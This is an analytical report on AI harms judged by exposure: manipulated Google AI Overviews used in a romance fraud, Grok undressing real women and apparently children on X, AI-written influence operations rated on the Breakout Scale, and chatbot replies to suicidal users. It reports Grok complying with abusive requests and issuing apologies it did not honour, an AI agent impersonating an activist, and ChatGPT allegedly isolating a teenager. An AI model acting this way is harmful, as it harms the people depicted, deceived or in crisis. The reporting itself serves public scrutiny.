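A false Overview can do serious damage even if very few people read it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports that an Oregon man and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. According to the FBI, the man used manipulated Overviews to make the women think he was a professional American football player. It is unclear how much of the money he would have got without the Overviews, but a woman who doubted him and looked him up on Google could have found his story confirmed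 at the top of the page.

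## Grok on X: one image generator with public and private channels

A wrong AI Overview usually appears on one searcher's screen at a time, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, can post its output on the social network X, where anyone can see it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, when xAI also owned X, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok also made such pictures privately, but X first responded to the outcry by restricting only Grok's public replies.

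### Three channels

Grok has its own account on X. Anyone could reply to somebody's photograph, tag the account and type an instruction, and Grok would post the altered photograph as a public reply.

Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reports that by 26 December, X's website also showed an edit button whenever a user moved the mouse over an image, including images in other people's posts. X's mobile app already offered the same function in a less noticeable menu. People could not opt out of having their pictures edited. Belanger's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* (2026) explains that the edited image stayed out of the public feed unless the user posted it.

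Grok also had a separate app and website, which gave the image to the person who asked for it and, TechSpot notes, did not share it publicly.

| Channel | Who saw the image first | Open to free users after 9 January? | Included in outside counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply on X | Anyone reading the conversation | No | Yes |
| Edit button on X | The user | Yes | No |
| Separate app and website | The user | Yes | No |

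### How the images reached the people in them

People usually called on Grok under someone else's post. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies, or about 93% of all mentions, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Some mentions were questions, but at least a quarter of all mentions were requests for images.

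An altered photograph therefore usually appeared directly below the original. X normally notifies people of replies to their posts, so the woman in the picture was likely to see it, as were any followers who opened her post. Those followers can include friends, colleagues and employers. The false claims about the Munich publishers, by contrast, appeared only to people who entered a particular search.

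*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in The Star, describes what happened to Maddie, a 23-year-old student. She had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. On New Year's Day she found that a stranger had asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and that another stranger had then asked for something more revealing. She and her friends reported the images to X but got no answer, and the images were still up when the article appeared. She asked Bloomberg not to use her full name because she worried about her job prospects.

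Complaining in public could make things worse. An influencer known as BBJess said the images of her became more extreme after she criticised them on X. Mikomi, a performer, posted a notice that she did not consent to Grok altering her photographs, and found that neither the notice nor blocking Grok's account had any effect. When victims objected in the replies, Grok often produced an apology and a promise to delete the image, but many of the images stayed up.

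Public replies also made the practice easy to copy, because readers saw both the picture and the instruction that produced it. Bouchaud found teenagers, mostly girls, who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests to Grok. Other users then asked for sexual or degrading versions in the comments. Five such requests appeared under one post, and Grok carried out all of them.

Musk's own posts probably encouraged imitation too. On 31 December he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the previous nine days. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. The new edit button and the news coverage were also drawing attention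 to Grok, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

### How many images Grok posted

Outsiders could count these images because Grok's account posted them publicly. Several did so, using different methods and definitions.

| Source of the count | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | AI model classified 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
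| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Analysed images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour |
| New York Times | 31 December – 8 January | Two AI models examined 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group | 29 December – 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 | About 3 million sexualised images, out of 4.6 million |

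The New York Times estimate averages about 8,300 images an hour over its whole period, and the CCDH estimate about 11,400. Oh's figure is lower than both, but all three are within a factor of two of each other. Oh also found that the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. But those sites may well produce more explicit images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok usually refused to show full nudity.

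CCDH extrapolated its total from a sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's finding that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and 65% of 4.6 million is about 3 million. With such a large sample, chance is unlikely to have changed the result by more than about 1%. The result depends far more on the definition of "sexualised", which covered any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's bikini picture would meet this definition. Neither CCDH's method nor the newspaper's could establish whether the person shown had consented, so the number of victims may be well below the number of images.

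The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, which extrapolates to about 23,000 in total. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture. Bouchaud checked the youngest-looking people in a separate sample of 20,000 by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, less than a third of CCDH's rate, but most of that sample dates from before the surge. Some later accounts call all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, although CCDH's category is broader than many legal definitions. Even the lower rate would imply thousands of sexualised images of children and very young women among the 4.6 million.

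These are counts of images, not views, and many of the images may have had very few viewers. But 20 viewers could be enough to humiliate a woman if they all knew her.

The counts also leave out everything made in private. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) states that CCDH sampled images that Grok had posted publicly on X. The little that outsiders learned about the private channels suggests that the content there was worse. WIRED found images made on Grok's website that were more disturbing than those on X, according to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*. WIRED could see them only because Google had indexed some pages not meant to be public. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse images, found that people had used the app to make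 sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

### What the restriction of 9 January could change

On 9 January (8 January in American reports), X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Free users could still make images with the edit button, and they could still use the separate app (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who called the change "insulting" and "not effective".

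X had thus reduced access to one of the ways images became public, while leaving the image generator available. This makes the restriction a partial test of how much public posting contributes to the harm, though a rough one, since subscribers could still get public replies and X made further changes only five days later.

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images Grok posted fell significantly, though they give no figure. The drop probably spared many people from finding a sexualised picture under their own post, and it gave other users fewer examples to copy. Subscribers also had a reason to be more careful, because X held their payment details and could identify them more easily.

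The fall in public images does not show how far production fell. If Grok had been posting 400,000 images a day and now posted 40,000, an outside count would show a 90% drop. But if users made half of the missing 360,000 in the app instead, total production would have fallen by only 45%. Only xAI's records could show how many users moved to the private channels.

The restriction also couldn't stop a user from sending a private image to the victim's classmates or posting it on X later. In exposure-pathway terms, a private image has a potential pathway to everyone who knows the victim. She may not know the image exists, in which case she can't report it or warn anyone.

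Some images are harmful even if no wider audience sees them. In Britain it is illegal to possess sexual images of children, including those made with AI. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, explains that sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime, and that from 6 February 2026 it would also be a crime to create or request one. Restricting public replies does not address images that their makers keep private.

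Public posting did at least expose the problem quickly. Researchers could measure the surge within days, and Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, less than a week after Musk's bikini picture. If Grok had offered the same functions only in its app, fewer victims would have been publicly humiliated, but the abuse might have continued much longer before anyone could show its scale.

### Later blocks on the images

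On 14 January X went further and said that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X blocked such edits of photographs worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they were illegal.

This measure reduced the hazard as well as the exposure, since an image that Grok refuses to make can't spread. A week later, though, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok was still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, even as it ignored most requests for bikinis. The new rules also did not cover the app or the website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the app could still undress real people in pictures.

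In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit AI-made content that was still on Grok's platform. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

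Other companies had similar technology but stricter rules. ChatGPT refused to put real people into sexualised clothing when Bloomberg tested it in January. Grok stood out because it edited strangers' photographs in this way for free, then posted the results where the strangers and their followers would find them. A test of whether a model could produce a convincing picture of a person in a bikini would therefore not have distinguished Grok from its competitors.

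### X's position

X put most of the responsibility on users. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. When X announced the January blocks, it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*.

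(Early news reports also quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", for example Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. But it came from the chatbot's own account.)

People who deliberately ask for such images bear responsibility for them, and the threat of a ban or prosecution may deter some. But punishment comes after the victim and her followers have seen the picture, and it depends on X acting on reports, which it did not do for Maddie. The number of people involved also makes punishment impractical. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online sex crimes, objected that X's own system had created the images, so X was not just hosting other people's uploads.

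### Investigations in the EU and Britain

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports by the end of 2026. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of them mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system.

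The law already required platforms to consider how harmful content might spread, but X's reports left out the system that produced and posted the images. An assessment of exposure is of little use if the company can choose which of its systems to include.

On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised" and is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before introducing Grok's functions. X could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Euronews (2026). In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in an older case, partly for giving researchers too little access to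 data, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports. Outside counts depend on such access. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, complains that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into AI-made sexual images on the platform, a problem he says goes far beyond Grok. The Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026.

In Britain, Ofcom opened its own investigation of X on 12 January. Ofcom's powers depend heavily on whether an image is public. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with one another, content found through a search service, and pornography. If a chatbot makes an image for one user without searching the web, the law generally applies only if the image is pornographic or the service lets the user share it with others. Ofcom concluded in February that it could not investigate illegal images made by the separate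 Grok service, although it could investigate the same images on X. It was still considering a case about whether the Grok service did enough to keep children away from pornography.

Data protection law does not have the same gap, because a company can violate it by misusing someone's photograph even if the result is never published. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, has been investigating since February whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful altered images.

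In February and March, Ofcom's researchers also tested X and Grok on X directly, using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and complaints about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found a way for accounts without age checks to reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children from harmful content. Ofcom has not yet made any findings on whether X broke the law. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

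### The EU ban on nudification tools

A new ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect under the EU's AI Act on 2 December 2026. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the ban covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell, launch or use such systems in the EU, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

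The EU ban applies whether or not anyone publishes the image, so unlike Ofcom's powers it can cover a private app. It also places a duty on providers before any image exists. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before putting a system on the EU market.

The EU ban may not cover many of the images that caused the scandal. A picture of a woman in a bikini does not necessarily show her intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, yet such pictures count towards CCDH's 3 million. The Commission's draft guidelines may make the boundary clearer. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027.

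Enforcement has barely begun. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports research showing that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading. Apple and Google run the main app stores, and Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, so they can make the tools harder to find even if European regulators cannot reach the operators.

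## AI-written propaganda: measuring risk by how far posts spread

People saw Grok's images at once because Grok posted them under photographs they were already looking at. People who use AI for propaganda usually have to find an audience themselves. In an influence operation, organisers try to sway opinion while hiding who they are, often behind fake accounts, invented journalists or sham news sites. A chatbot can write the posts in seconds and in many languages, but they may still go unread. The most widely used scale for rating these operations is based mainly on how far their content spreads.

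### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, published the Breakout Scale in 2020 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He developed it further in an essay for a collection introduced by Jackson and Smith (2022). The scale rates an operation by how many communities its content reaches and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news or other content, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include social networks, traditional media and statements by celebrities. The scale has six categories, inspired by those for tropical storms.

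| Category | What happens | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content stays in one community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without leaving its community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 sites, mostly unnoticed |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
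| 4 | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A Los Angeles Times article that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify it | The British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| 6 | It affects policy, diplomacy or events, or poses a credible risk of doing so | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an Indian operation |

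The scale measures what Nimmo calls "potential impact". To find out whether an operation changed minds, researchers would need much more data and would have to analyse it afterwards. An investigator who has just discovered an operation needs to judge its urgency within days, and can already see which platforms and communities it has reached. Propaganda can't persuade people who never see it, so a lack of exposure is good evidence that an operation failed. Wide exposure is much weaker evidence of success, because people may see a post and ignore it.

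The first five categories therefore cover only one part of expected harm, the number of people exposed, and leave out the chance that each person believes or acts on what they see. Even exposure is measured only roughly. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category 1 if its posts never leave the page, since its followers already agree with it, while a post seen by two small groups of strangers on the same platform can be in Category 2. This approach is better suited to operations that try to win converts than to those that try to stir up existing supporters. The second kind may look harmless on the scale until the supporters act and the operation jumps to Category 6.

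The rating also helps investigators decide whether to publish their findings. Nimmo suggests telling the platforms about a Category 3 operation but not immediately telling the public, because press coverage could push it into Category 4. A Category 5 or 6 operation already has a large audience or a serious effect, so investigators have more reason to expose it at once.

Posts from the same operation can fall into very different categories. In November 2020, Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, posted a video about the American COVID-19 epidemic. Only the network's own accounts shared it, so it was rated Category 2. Another Spamouflage video on the same subject reached Category 5 because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

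### Six tweets from one prompt

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains a clear example of how much a post's spread depends on the account that publishes it. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, and named the operation "Fish Food". At least some of the users were probably in Russia. The users wrote posts for Rybar's own channels and for accounts with no declared connection to it.

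A user once asked ChatGPT for a batch of tweets in a single prompt and got seven. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The same model wrote both tweets in response to the same instruction, but one got about 2,600 times as many views. A test of ChatGPT's ability to write propaganda would not have predicted this difference. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was a more likely explanation than the use of AI to write the text.

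Follower counts don't explain the whole gap, though. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, so if views had risen in proportion, the smaller account's tweet would have had about 200 views instead of 57. The remaining difference could come from the wording, the time of posting, X's ranking system or other users' retweets.

This was not a controlled experiment. The six tweets had different texts, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random, so the operators may have given the best one to the largest account. OpenAI counted the followers on 26 January 2026, and the numbers may have been different when the tweets appeared. It also gave figures only for the two extremes of a single batch. A proper test would assign several texts, including some written by people, at random to accounts of different sizes, much as Salganik and colleagues assigned listeners to separate music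 markets. Because AI wrote all six tweets, the comparison shows that AI text is not enough to attract readers, but not whether it attracted more or fewer than a human propagandist's text would have.

The example is still useful for deciding how to respond to such an operation. When OpenAI bans the users, they lose one writing tool but keep their audience, including about 1.4 million subscribers to Rybar's main Telegram channel. They can write the next post themselves or use another model. If X removed the account with 600,000 followers, they would have to build or buy another.

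OpenAI put "Fish Food" at the top of Category 3 because its content had spread widely on social media but, as far as OpenAI could see, not to mainstream news outlets. The main user had also asked for help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, including a network of local agents and a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project. OpenAI did not raise the rating because it found no sign that anyone had carried out the proposals.

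### Operations that found other routes, or none

"No Bell", another operation in the February report, attracted few followers on social media. It probably originated in Russia, and it ran Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. One had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. But the operation also placed long articles on real African news websites, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. A photograph said to show him also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's old profile.

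Because of these articles, OpenAI rated "No Bell" at the low end of Category 4, above "Fish Food". OpenAI gave no readership figures, so fewer people may have read the Godsin articles than saw the one popular tweet. The higher category reflects a different kind of exposure, since readers may trust an article on a familiar news site more than a stranger's tweet, and may not use X at all. AI helped by producing text that editors would accept. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist, and sometimes to avoid long dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing.

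A campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had a far larger organisation behind it but hardly any audience. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit her. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtag and found YouTube videos with no more than four views each. The most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Most of the tweets had no likes, replies or reposts.

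The search probably missed some posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But the user's own figures also showed low engagement across the wider effort. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had passed even the modest threshold of 300 shares or comments.

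The campaign failed because its operators lacked accounts that real people followed, not because ChatGPT refused to help. The operators had hundreds of staff and, according to the user, Chinese models that they could run on their own computers. OpenAI did not rate this campaign on the Breakout Scale, but under Nimmo's definitions it would probably be in Category 2, only because the posts appeared on several platforms. A campaign with four views on YouTube and a few on Pixiv can therefore rank above one with a large following on a single partisan page.

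OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two more Chinese campaigns. In one, users posing as Americans had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. The other campaign criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI rated it Category 1. (The report attaches that rating to the tariff campaign and gives the data-centre campaign no separate one.)

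By August, OpenAI was paying more attention to what an operation had built. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from other publications, some with the wrong author's name. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Most of these posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

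OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3 but thought its infrastructure more significant than its audience. Brandt agrees in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The institute listed as experts at least three people who work or have worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt is a fellow, and none of them had heard of the institute. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings, and its website stayed online, leaving a potential exposure pathway to journalists and officials who might one day cite the index. A rating based on current spread gives little weight to that possibility, so Nimmo advises investigators to keep tracking persistent operations even while they are in the lowest categories.

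| Operation | What is known about its audience | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food" | 57 to more than 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | Top of Category 3 |
| "No Bell" | Small Facebook pages; articles on African news sites, readership unknown | Low Category 4 |
| Campaign against Takaichi | At most 108 views for any image found on Pixiv, 4 for any video on YouTube | None given |
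| Data-centre campaign | No meaningful spread found | None given separately |
| Tariff campaign | Little or no engagement | Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low Category 3 |

An operation can receive a high rating even when AI did little of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that they also used it to make fake leaked documents.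 But much of the material published by their sham research centre seems to have been original work by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians.

### What AI adds to propaganda

AI makes it cheaper to produce propaganda in bulk. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study in the journal PNAS Nexus, examined a website with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. After the change, the site produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers could not observe what the site would have produced over the same months without AI, so some of the growth may have had other causes, such as a larger budget.

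Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more recent examples of misuse of its chatbot, Claude. A French advertising agency used a single Claude account to run about 70 sham news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response, and the company rated the operation Category 2. A man in rural Bangladesh used 29 accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams.

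AI-written propaganda can also persuade people who read it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues tested articles written by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that 43.5% of participants who read these articles agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group. The articles therefore persuaded some readers, but this comparison doesn't show whether they were more persuasive than human propaganda.

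The participants in that experiment had a reason to read the articles, whereas a propagandist on X has to compete for attention. If each view of a "Fish Food" tweet had the same effect as reading one of those articles, the tweet with 57 views would have persuaded about 11 people, and the one with 150,000 about 29,000. A new model that doubled the persuasive effect would persuade only about 11 more people with the first tweet, while posting the original text from the larger account would persuade nearly 29,000 more. The real effect of a tweet is probably much smaller, but improving the text would still matter far less than changing the account.

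A model's capability can still affect exposure. Most posts fail to spread, so an operation that can produce ten times as many has more chances of a rare success, provided platforms don't remove them faster. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people who make propaganda in India and people who counter it in Taiwan. They found that AI was useful mainly for working faster across languages and formats, and for evading detection by people and software. An account that avoids detection for longer can keep its audience and has more time to gain followers. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal risks, so deceiving people about a text's origin is not always the aim.

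### Companies as judges of their own products

OpenAI judges the misuse of its own product, and it benefits if readers conclude that misuse has little effect. It decides which operations to investigate and report, and outsiders can't see most of the prompts. The June report also concerned campaigns against the data centres that OpenAI's business depends on. OpenAI acknowledged that Americans have genuine worries about energy prices and said the operation did not appear to have shifted opinion. Even so, it has an interest in drawing attention to foreign involvement in criticism of its industry.

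There are some checks on OpenAI's account. Meta supplied the lead that started the "No Bell" investigation, and after OpenAI shared information about the Burke Institute, Meta disrupted related activity on its own platforms. OpenAI also published the Category 5 rating for "Dark Clark", which suggests that it doesn't always play down the danger. Brandt wants AI companies to publish such reports regularly, because they can see activity that governments and social networks may miss.

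OpenAI knows what a user typed but usually has to rely on public view counts, other companies or the user's own boasts to learn what happened next. Operations that run all their models on their own computers may never appear in its reports, and the operations it catches may be more careless than the ones it misses.

Early detection also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Anthropic says it sometimes stops an operation before it has built an audience. A Category 2 rating then describes how far the operation had spread when Anthropic stopped it, which is poor evidence of how far it would have spread otherwise.

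### Operations that need only a few people

Anthropic has also objected to relying on the scale alone. In April 2025, after finding a commercial operation that used Claude to run fake personas, it called for additional ways to assess operations that build relationships and become part of a community. Such operations can succeed without a viral post. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, develops this objection, arguing that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but fails for those that don't need wide exposure. The paper proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and information contained in the models themselves.

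An operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows the problem. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his account, and hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also built profiles of people in Iran that included their arrest history.

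Anthropic rated this operation Category 2, the same as the French agency's network of news sites, which few people read. Yet a person who confides in a supposed friend may reveal names or agree to take a risk, while someone who scrolls past a false article usually loses nothing. More exposure could have ruined the impersonation, since the real activist would have been more likely to hear about it.

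Some of the Chinese activity that OpenAI found was equally narrow. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi also described operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI could not verify this, but if it happened, the message only had to reach the dissident.

Category 6 of the scale partly addresses this problem, because it depends on effects and does not require a large audience. An operation that changed a government's policy by deceiving one minister would belong there. But investigators have to discover the effect first. Anthropic found that an operation directed by officials of the United Arab Emirates had written testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, who were to appear as independent witnesses on the war in Sudan. Anthropic wrote in its list of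 trends that the testimony was delivered, but in its account of the case it wrote that it could not confirm that any reached its intended audience. It rated the operation Category 3 for its activity on social media, and said a higher rating would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

Measuring such operations would require evidence that public view counts don't provide, such as how long a target kept talking and whether they did what the operator wanted. The operators may know, but outsiders often can't check their figures. In a Malaysian case, the dashboard that operators used to run and track their fake accounts recorded engagement in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify this. The company that runs the chatbot may have the conversation, but even a full transcript may not show what the target did afterwards.

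## Private chatbot conversations: harm with one reader, and chats that leaked

Unlike the covert operation that targeted the activist's contacts in Iran, most private chatbot conversations involve only one person, and nobody else reads them unless the company's staff do. The chatbot's answers can still do serious harm, especially to someone in distress, and the conversations may not stay private.

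### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

About 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies this share by roughly 800 million weekly users and gets 1.2 million people. (Anyone in crisis in the United States can call or text 988.)

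By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. But the update doesn't report a new share, and OpenAI had kept changing its models and safeguards. We also can't work out how many people are affected over a year from a weekly figure without knowing how many of them are counted in more than one week.

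OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that its system wrongly flags some conversations. Suppose, using invented rates, that 0.1% of 800 million users show such signs, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag 720,000 people correctly and about 400,000 by mistake, or 0.14% of users in total. When the signs are this rare, a very small error rate can account for a third of the people flagged.

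The share doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many of these people were distressed before they opened the app, and some probably opened it for that reason. In the US government's yearly survey of drug use and mental health, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the previous year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would receive such messages even if it had no effect on anyone. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use a chatbot, or randomly assign people to different versions and follow them afterwards.

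How the model answers is easier to measure. Clinicians working with OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model, in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In an automated test, the update followed OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of hard cases, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose these cases because models tend to fail them, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. What counts as a failure is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

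Even a low failure rate would affect a lot of people. If one in 100 of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer in a given week, that would be 12,000 people, each the only one to read the answer they got.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in a state court in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless. They say his conversations with ChatGPT became friendlier over time until it took on "the role of confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that the chatbot isolated him from the people who loved him, and that OpenAI documented the themes of the conversations in detail but never stopped them. They argue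 that the company could have blocked the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, since it already uses such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

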